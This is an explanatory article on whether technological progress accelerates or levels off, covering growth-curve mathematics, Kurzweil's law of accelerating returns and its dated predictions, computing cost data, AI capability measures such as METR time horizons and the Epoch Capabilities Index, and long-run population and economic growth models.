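# Does technology progress exponentially or level off? Accelerating change, flat measures and the evidence for a break

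## The shapes a progress curve can take

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make and do, and in how cheaply they can do it. Writers disagree about its long-run shape. Some expect it to speed up without limit, as the American inventor Ray Kurzweil does in his "law of accelerating returns". Others expect it to compound at a steady rate, and still others expect each technology, and eventually technology as a whole, to level off toward a ceiling. Economists have debated the question using centuries of output and population figures, engineers using data on chips, and more recently AI researchers using test scores.

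Much of the disagreement is about definitions and how the data are plotted. Two people can look at the same numbers and both be right when one says progress is accelerating and the other says it isn't, because one means the yearly gains and the other the percentage growth.

### Six curves from one starting point

In this section, y is the quantity being measured, t is the time in years, and y0 is the value of y at the start. The yearly gain is the amount y increases in a year, and the growth rate is that gain divided by the current value of y. A yearly gain of 10 is a growth rate of 10% when y is 100, but only 1% when y is 1,000.

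Linear growth adds the same amount every year: y = y0 + a·t. Because the yearly gain a stays constant while y increases, the percentage growth rate falls.

In exponential growth, the growth rate k is constant and y = y0·exp(k·t), where exp(x) means 2.718… to the power x. The doubling time is also constant, at 0.693/k, or about 6.9 years for k = 0.1 per year.

Growth is superexponential when its proportional growth rate rises over time. In one simple version, the rate starts at k and rises by a fixed amount c each year, which gives y = y0·exp(k·t + c·t²/2). Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case, in which the curve would reach infinity at a finite date T. Its formula is y = y0/(1 − t/T)^(1/e), where e is a positive constant.

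An asymptotic curve approaches a ceiling C in ever smaller steps because it closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each year: y = C − (C − y0)·exp(−k·t).

An S-curve (also called a logistic curve or sigmoid) also has a ceiling but starts out nearly exponential: y = C/(1 + (C/y0 − 1)·exp(−k·t)). Its yearly gains grow until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and shrink after it.

In the table every curve starts at 100, and both ceilings stand at 1,000.

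| Shape | Formula | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 10t | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 400 |
| Exponential | 100·exp(0.1t) | 100 | 165 | 272 | 448 | 739 | 2,009 |
| Superexponential, rate up one point a year | 100·exp(0.1t + 0.005t²) | 100 | 187 | 448 | 1,380 | 5,460 | 180,804 |
| Hyperbolic | 100/(1 − 0.05t)² | 100 | 178 | 400 | 1,600 | infinite | no value |
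| Asymptotic | 1,000 − 900·exp(−0.1t) | 100 | 454 | 669 | 799 | 878 | 955 |
| S-curve | 1,000/(1 + 9·exp(−0.1t)) | 100 | 155 | 232 | 332 | 451 | 691 |

People use "levelling off" for both curves with a ceiling, though the two behave differently early on. The asymptotic curve slows from the first day, gaining 354 in the first five years and 79 between years 15 and 20. Over the same periods, the S-curve gains 55 and then 119, and it doesn't reach its inflection point until about year 22. If the ceiling is far away, the early S-curve is practically an exponential. With a ceiling of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the S-curve reaches 734 in year 20, against 739 for the exponential. No real measurement of technology is precise enough to distinguish the two, which causes most of the trouble with fitting S-curves to data.

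### One equation for falling, constant and exploding growth

A single equation covers several of these shapes:

dy/dt = k·y^(1+e)

If y rises at a speed of k·y^(1+e), its growth rate, which is that speed divided by y, is k·y^e. When e is below 0, the growth rate falls as y gets bigger (e = −1 gives linear growth and e = −½ gives quadratic growth). When e is 0, the growth rate stays at k and growth is exponential. When e is above 0, the growth rate rises as y gets bigger, so y grows faster than exponentially.

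Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, give the general solution. In the notation used here it is

y(t) = y0·(1 − e·k·y0^e·t)^(−1/e)

for any e other than 0. When e is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at the time 1/(e·k·y0^e), and y goes to infinity there. The hyperbolic row of the table has e = ½, k = 0.01 and y0 = 100, so the blow-up comes at 1/(0.5 × 0.01 × 10) = 20 years. A year earlier y is still only 40,000.

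Under this equation, the value becomes infinite in a finite time because each doubling takes a fixed fraction, 2^(−e), of the time the previous one took. With e = 1 that fraction is one half. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a toy model of this kind by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

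People can use a hyperbolic curve without believing that the quantity it describes will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in his field believes this; they expect the model to fit for a while and then fail, much as an exponential fits the start of many processes that later level off. Demographers once dismissed a hyperbolic model of world population as senseless mathematics. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) replies that the blow-up date, when the model reaches infinity, should count as "the signature of a transition to a new regime", a date by which a different pattern must take over.

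An S-curve can also become a hyperbola if growth raises the ceiling, so a ceiling forces a plateau only when growth can't move it. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* starts from the logistic equation, in which a population grows toward a ceiling, and lets the ceiling rise faster than in proportion to the population. The braking term then drops out, leaving the equation above with a positive e.

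In this equation, all superexponential growth blows up, but Ord shows that this is an artefact of raising y to a power. If the speed of growth is some other function f(y), the time needed to climb a small step is the step divided by f(y), and growth blows up only if those times, added up as y goes to infinity, have a finite sum. With f(y) = y·log(y), the sum is infinite. The result is a double exponential, y0 raised to the power exp(t), which grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. A blow-up is also impossible if improvement comes in rounds that each take at least some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Ord concludes that superexponential growth without a singularity is the default case and the hyperbola is the special one. His argument concerns AI systems that improve AI systems,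 but the arithmetic holds for any feedback loop that takes time to complete.

### What a logarithmic scale does

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. The slope shows the growth rate, so exponential growth, which has a constant rate, appears as a straight line. Superexponential growth still bends upward, and hyperbolic growth steepens toward the vertical. Linear growth, which is a straight line on an ordinary scale, bends over and flattens, as does an asymptotic curve.

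The S-curve misleads people because on a log chart it runs almost straight and then flattens, without forming an S. Its growth rate, k·(1 − y/C), falls from the start, imperceptibly at first, and has dropped to half of k by the inflection point. The sign of an S-curve on a log chart is therefore a falling slope.

Plotting 1/y^e against time also turns a hyperbola into a straight line, which falls to zero on the blow-up date. This requires knowing or estimating the exponent e.

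Taking the logarithm of a quantity can change the name of its curve's shape, even though the underlying progress is the same. Ord gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength, and the ratio of two players' basic strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, so their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are true, and neither is obviously the natural one. A blow-up appears on both scales, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth counts as "exponential" or "superexponential" depends on the scale, so a claim that uses those words means little without the units.

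### Three meanings of "accelerating"

In everyday speech, progress accelerates when each year brings more than the last. Exponential growth accelerates in this sense. The curve in the table gains 65 in its first five years and 291 between years 15 and 20, and a savings account at a fixed interest rate earns a bigger interest payment every year. An S-curve also accelerates before its inflection point, and so does quadratic growth, even though its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

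Economists and forecasters often use "accelerating" in a stronger sense, to mean that the growth rate itself rises. A savings account with a fixed interest rate doesn't accelerate in this sense, and neither does any other plain exponential. For the account to accelerate, the bank would have to keep raising the interest rate.

The strongest claim is that growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling time is a fixed fraction of the last, say 70%. People can easily mistake a rising growth rate, which is a weaker claim, for hyperbolic growth because the two look much the same over a short record. In the table, the hyperbolic curve takes 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.1 years for its first four doublings, each about 0.71 times the one before. The superexponential curve without a blow-up takes 5.4, 4.0, 3.3 and 2.9 years, so it completes its first two doublings sooner than the hyperbolic curve. It becomes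 clear only later that the hyperbolic curve's doubling times add up to a finite total and the other curve's don't. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, there is no singularity, even though the acceleration can look like the approach to one.

Plain exponential growth accelerates only in the sense that its yearly gains get larger. Much of the talk about "accelerating" technology describes only this kind of growth, which can still be dramatic.

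### Level jumps and slope changes

Real data arrive in lumps, and a trend can break in two quite different ways. A level jump lifts the series once, after which the old slope resumes. A slope change alters the speed for good. Take an index that has been rising by 10 a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
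| Level jump of 15 in year 3 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 | 185 |
| Slope change to 15 a year after year 2 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 135 | 150 | 165 | 180 | 195 |

In year 3 the level jump looks bigger, with a gain of 25 against 15 for the slope change. By year 5 both series stand at 165, so you can't tell from that year's value alone which kind of break happened. You can tell from the yearly gains, which fall back to 10 after the jump but stay at 15 after the slope change. The jump puts the index a year and a half ahead of the old trend and leaves it there, while the slope change adds another half-year of lead every year.

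For a quantity that grows exponentially, a level jump multiplies all later values by the same factor, while a slope change shortens the doubling time. Both can occur together. A slope change can be very large without changing the curve's shape. Ord imagines progress following the same path ten times as fast, with a decade's worth every year, and regards that as dangerous enough in the case of AI.

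A one-time switch to a faster doubling time is also easy to mistake for superexponential growth. A smooth curve fitted to ten years of slow exponential growth followed by two years of fast exponential growth will have a growth rate that rises throughout, even though the rate in the data rose only once. Statistical tests can help separate the two cases, but they need several data points after the change, which forecasters usually don't have yet.

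### The measure and the impact

Suppose a household's internet connection gets faster by one megabit per second every year, and a film needs five to play without stopping. The family watches nothing online for four years, then watches films every evening in the fifth. From the twentieth year to the thirtieth, the extra speed makes no difference to their evenings. Connection speed is the underlying measure, which tracks the technology directly. The hours of film watched are its impact, or what the technology changes in the world. The underlying measure rises in a straight line throughout, while the impact is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. People debating whether home internet "took off" would need to specify which of the two they meant.

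One of two measures that often underlie AI progress curves is the time horizon, from METR, a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.

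A 50% horizon of two hours describes tasks that take a person two hours; the model may need ten minutes or a day. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR plots it on a log chart, where a straight line means exponential progress, as Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The horizon depends on the kind of task, and METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter. In November 2026 METR introduced far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

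The time horizon could also, in principle, become infinite without a model's abilities becoming unlimited. Ord compares it to an engineer's mean time between failures. If a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the set, whatever their length, its horizon would be infinite, while a chart of success rates would show it reaching 100%.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single number per model, with more credit for success on harder tests. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version called the AECI that includes unreleased models and private tests. Its values aren't comparable point for point with ECI values.

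In Epoch AI's formula for the ECI, a model's expected score on any one benchmark follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the model's ECI rises past the benchmark's difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the expected score is 25% at an ECI of 140, 48% at 145 and 72% at 150. Scores on each benchmark therefore eventually level off near 100%, while the ECI, which combines the benchmarks, can keep rising.

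Epoch AI estimates that when the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that held, a straight line on the index and an exponential on METR's chart showed the same progress in different units. There may be no answer to which of the two shows the "real" shape. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Epoch AI is more hopeful about its index and holds that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But it attaches meaning only to changes in the slope, with a steepening line indicating faster progress.

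## Kurzweil's argument that change accelerates

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that progress accelerates in the stronger sense, with a growth rate that itself rises. He named it the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), set it out step by step in a 2001 essay and based a book on it, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

The idea is older than Kurzweil. In a 1904 chapter called "A Law of Acceleration", the American historian Henry Adams used coal as his measure and noted that world output had doubled about every ten years since 1840. The designer Buckminster Fuller later guessed that human knowledge took 1,500 years to double after the year 1, then 250 years, then 150. Kurzweil claims both plain exponential growth, as in Adams's coal figures, and growth whose doubling time shrinks, as in Fuller's estimates.

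### The premises

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress involves feedback, because people use the best tools of one generation to make the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he points out that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now design new computers on existing ones. He infers that the "returns" of the process, such as speed or cheapness, grow exponentially. He adds a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows. Finally, he argues that any one method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve and reaches its limit, but a new method then takes over and the overall growth continues.

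He also gives a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a speed proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows at a speed proportional to itself, which is the general growth equation with e = 0, or a plain exponential. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending, N, and lets W grow at a speed proportional to N times V. The growth rate of W is then proportional to N. If N grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and V follows a double exponential. (The final formula he prints is a slightly different curve, whose growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, but the equation he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

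All the acceleration in this model comes from spending. If spending levels off, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computers can't outgrow the economy forever. The first loop is also weak because it assumes that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge. If each advance is harder to find than the last, e falls below 0 and the same feedback produces slowing growth. Kurzweil considers his model conservative because he thinks innovations multiply each other's effects.

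Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean change so fast that people with unaided brains can't follow it. He doesn't mean a mathematical singularity, and he writes that growth rates will stay finite.

The essay's most quoted claim is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Counting ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times and so on gives 20,460 years, which matches his figure. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. Bess's *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* recounts the 2005 version, in which the whole 20th century amounts to 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and the same amount arrives again within 14 years and then within another seven. By that account, the world made twice as much progress between 2000 and 2021 as in the whole 20th century. Nobody can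 check this directly because overall progress has no unit, so the argument has to rest on things people can measure.

### The price of computing

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The machines span five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where he had expected a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

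Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of the five. By itself it is a plain exponential, so it isn't evidence that the growth rate is rising. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed a doubling every year in 1965, but a decade later he expected a slower pace. Kurzweil's case for acceleration therefore depends on what happened before and after Moore's law.

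The economist William Nordhaus built a longer series on the same question in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices with calculation by hand. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated early machines by their addition times, later ones by formulas that also include memory, and recent ones by standard test programs. To check that switching measures hadn't distorted the results, he had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times faster than a person in this test and 410 billion times faster by his index. He found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

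*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends this approach to 2022. It uses the prices and test scores of central processors (CPUs) and adds graphics processors (GPUs), which now do most AI work. The table converts both sets of growth rates into doubling times. The last column comes from the equation Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, in which the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century.

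| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time, years | Doubling time in the fitted equation, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculators | No clear growth | 3.1 (from 1900) |
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 | 1.2 |
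| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Nordhaus's figures up to 2006 broadly support Kurzweil's claim that change accelerates. Computing improved much faster after the Second World War than before it, and faster after 1985 than in the previous four decades. But Nordhaus found almost no improvement in cost until a sharp break, which his statistical test dates to 1944, give or take a few years. After the break, the pace of improvement was uneven, and it fell for two decades. Much of the upward bend in Kurzweil's smooth curve could therefore come from this one break.

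Kurzweil's equation implies that computing per dollar improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while the typical machines in Nordhaus's data improved less than tenfold between the late 19th century and the 1940s. The early data are poor, and Nordhaus warns that estimates for the same old machine can differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size are much too small to reconcile the data with Kurzweil's smooth curve.

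The slow decade after 1975 is also relevant to the premise that a new method takes over when the old one runs out. The physicist Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, accepts that one S-curve can follow another, but argues in *There will be no singularity extended* (2011) that periods of slow growth come between them. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown in his series, so it's unclear whether it was one of these periods.

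After 2005 the measured doubling times lengthened, while the equation predicted ever shorter ones. Coyle and Hampton give a physical reason. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use. Once they couldn't, heat limited how fast each processor could run. (The 21-year doubling time for recent CPUs is partly a quirk of one of the four tests, on which calculations became more expensive. Without that test it's about eight years.) Their summary dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their tables show that the rate had already halved after 2005, even with the two kinds of chip combined.

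GPUs took over from CPUs as the fastest-improving hardware, much as Kurzweil's last premise would suggest. The seven newest points on an updated version of his chart are all Nvidia GPUs. This change kept the price of computing falling, but more slowly than in the 1990s.

### The milestone plot

*The Singularity Is Near* also contains a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology. For each milestone, the chart plots how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall near a straight line, which runs from milestones billions of years apart to milestones decades apart.

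But memory alone can produce this line. If you list one event from a thousand years ago, one from a hundred, one from ten and one from last year, the gaps between them are 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line on such a chart. Anyone who remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past will get a similar line, and someone making the list in 1500 would have found history speeding up toward 1500.

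In his defence, Kurzweil said that he had combined 15 independent lists. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that he knew those lists well, because they came from two of his own articles. One expert had given him milestones without dates, and Modis had added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. A third came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. The 15th was an average of 13 of the others. Even if the lists were independent, combining them would only cancel out individual quirks, not a bias toward recent events that the people who wrote them probably share.

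In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a writer who otherwise agreed with him noticed that Kurzweil's milestone chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. The writer extended the line to 2005 and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend the line, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't show the future. He wrote that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past, and that forecasts should come from charts with an ordinary time axis. That's a fair answer, but it means the chart can't support the dates in his book.

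Modis had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the milestones and preferred the S-curve, which implied that change was already at its fastest. In an update some 20 years later, he pointed out that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had occurred. The S-curve put the next one around 2033.

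The result of this test depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, includes AI as a new milestone on a par with the internet and expects the next around 2050. If AI counts, it came later than the exponential predicts and earlier than the S-curve predicts. Modis (2026) still argues that the acceleration may soon end. He admitted in 2006 that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously", and that seems right for both curves. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that the physicist Jonathan Huebner puts the peak of innovation in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. With results that far apart, we can learn very little from counting milestones about whether progress is accelerating.

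### Technologies other than computing

Kurzweil claims that his law applies to all technology. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* objects that his charts cover successes such as memory chips, hard drives and internet hosts, but leave out the technologies that broke the pattern.

A better test needs a wide range of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 of them, choosing whatever had usable data, from transistors to beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

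log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

The drift μ is a constant that differs from one technology to another. The effects of shocks are permanent, so an unusually large drop in one year lowers the whole later path, and forecasts get less certain the further ahead they reach. In the simplest version, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift.

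Farmer and Lafond tested this by making 6,391 forecasts from past data. For each past year, they used only the previous five changes in cost to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the model predicts once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some carry-over of shocks from one year to the next. Trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were too small and too rare to make the forecasts useless.

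The rates vary widely. DNA sequencing got about 57% cheaper each year, hard drives 44%, transistors 39% and computer memory 36%. Solar modules got 10% cheaper a year, and milk 2%. Those first four and laser diodes were the only technologies that improved by more than about 11% a year, and all five store, process, read or transmit information. Among the 13 technologies the researchers dropped, crude oil showed no clear trend and nuclear electricity became more expensive. Coal, whose price they tracked separately, cost about as much as it had in 1890, after inflation.

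Many technologies outside computing have their own slower version of Moore's law, with costs that fall exponentially. For much of technology, though not all, this supports Kurzweil's first claim, that returns are exponential. It does not support his second claim, that the exponential rates themselves rise, because forecasts that assumed a constant rate worked well.

But this isn't strong evidence against rising rates. Most of the cost records cover only 10 to 25 years, and in Kurzweil's equation the growth rate rises by only about a fifth in 15 years, which would be hard to see among the shocks. Farmer and Lafond also note that computers have improved superexponentially over longer spans, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

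The follow-up paper *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) bears on Kurzweil's premise about resources. If investment and production drive progress, cumulative production should predict costs better than time does. The paper reports that it does, but only slightly. Forecasts based on production and on time usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### The dated predictions

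*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restates the law mainly as a claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance helps people design the next. Kurzweil extends his computing chart into the 2020s and keeps his two main dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

Several of Kurzweil's earlier dates have passed. He predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write displays directly onto our retinas. That didn't happen. In the 2001 essay he expected supercomputers to match the human brain by 2010, which he estimated would take 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The fastest machine in late 2006 ran at about 2.8 × 10^14, according to Nordhaus, and the top speed had been growing by 87% a year. At that pace, supercomputers would reach Kurzweil's estimate in 2013, so he was only a few years too early.

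His price forecast was much further off. The essay predicted that $1,000 would buy one human brain's worth of computing around 2023, which on his equation required almost a ten-millionfold improvement from 2000. Coyle and Hampton found that CPUs improved about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, with individual tests ranging from just over tenfold to almost a thousandfold. Kurzweil allowed another factor of 100 because the simple calculations in neural networks are cheaper than ordinary ones. Even with that allowance, the shortfall is roughly 800-fold, and still more than a hundredfold on the most favourable tests. He thought that errors of a few orders of magnitude hardly mattered, since he expected a hundredfold improvement to take only about six years. At the rate GPUs have improved since 2015, it would take about 25 years.

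His forecasts about what computers would do have held up better than his forecasts about their price. He expected them to read and understand documents by the 2010s, and language models could do this convincingly a few years later. Developers achieved this by using far more computing, even though it had not become as cheap as he had forecast. Coyle and Hampton note that the amount needed to train recent models has grown at an accelerating pace.

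Kurzweil's forecast that an AI will pass as human by 2029 is still open. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* describes his $20,000 bet on it with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor, and the objections of neuroscientists and AI researchers who thought the date unrealistic. Kurzweil expected researchers to achieve this by reverse engineering the brain, but today's leading systems came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text, so he could win the bet despite being wrong about the method.

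Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). That date depends heavily on his forecast for the price of computing, which has fallen much more slowly since 2005 than he predicted.

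## World economic growth: one accelerating curve or a few jumps

Estimates of world population and output go back to the Stone Age, while good records of computing cover little more than a century. The estimates are therefore the longest record available for testing whether progress follows one smooth accelerating curve or moves in a few jumps. For most of that time, population is also a rough measure of technology, because better tools and crops mostly led to more people rather than richer ones.

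### The population formula of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for infinite world population: Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations because the animals compete, but that people communicate and cooperate, so larger numbers might speed up their growth. They fitted a hyperbola to two dozen population estimates, from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

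N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years (2026.87 is 13 November 2026). This corresponds to an e of about 1 in the general growth equation, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population.

At the start of 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. *Population Growth and Technological Change*, by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), puts the actual population that year at 3.02 billion. The table uses Kremer's figures up to 1990 and, for 2024, the United Nations estimate reported in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

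| Date | Formula, billions | Population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | a little over 8.2 |

The formula predicted world population well for about three decades after publication. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still ahead of the formula. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited by IBTimes UK, thinks the population fell behind around 1993. After that the gap widened quickly. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date an error of 5.5 years, but even if the date were moved 11 years later, the formula would still give 13 billion people for 2024.

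The growth rate had departed from the curve much earlier. By Kremer's figures, the population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula implies about 1.6%, and by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when it implies 2.4%. The total stayed ahead of the formula for some years longer only because of its earlier lead, so anyone watching only the total would have noticed the break late.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

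Von Foerster and his colleagues had no economic theory behind their curve, and Kremer supplied one. He started with an economy in which output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

output = A·p^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each person added to the same land increases output by less than the one before. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), which therefore falls as the population grows.

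Kremer then assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that people have more surviving children when income is above subsistence and fewer when it is below. An invention raises income for a while, but the population then grows until income falls back to subsistence, so the lasting effect is a larger population. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better eventually supports about 3% more people.

To close the loop, he assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea costs the same to invent whether a hundred people use it or a million, so a larger population produces more ideas without having to share them out. The growth rate of technology is then g·p, where g measures each person's inventiveness. Combining this with the effect of technology on population gives

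growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

Twice as many people grow twice as fast, which is von Foerster's hyperbola with an explanation attached.

In the theory, growth depends on how many people can learn from one another, which over thousands of years means roughly everyone in the world. It therefore doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. As Kremer points out, Belgium is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere.

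Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year, and the fitted line had an intercept close to zero, as the model predicts. When he estimated the exponent e instead of assuming it, his estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960.

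Kremer also used a natural experiment: around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the sea and separated several populations. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. He compared the regions' population densities around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, with the densities his model implies when fitted to the Old World.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
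|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates a 1 in 120 probability that the five regions would fall into this order by chance.

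This is probably his best evidence, because it depends much less on ancient population estimates than the long series does. But it has only five cases, the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the model is off by a factor of six for the Americas. The comparison supports the link between population and ideas better than any particular growth curve.

### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a short series of exponentials, in which the world economy grows at a steady rate until a much faster way of growing takes over. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted two versions of this idea to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. One adds up four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, uses three and lets each transition be sharp or gradual.

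| Era | Doubling time, preferred version | Becomes dominant | Doubling time, four exponentials | Becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | none | none | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

In the preferred version of Hanson's model, the world economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's model had an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

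Only the transition to farming is sharp in Hanson's model, although people often describe all his eras as separated by abrupt jumps. Farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. In the preferred version of the model, the change from farming to industry is so gradual that industry becomes dominant only in 2020. The model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the economy was taking about 15 years to double, which Hanson explained by saying that the transition was still under way.

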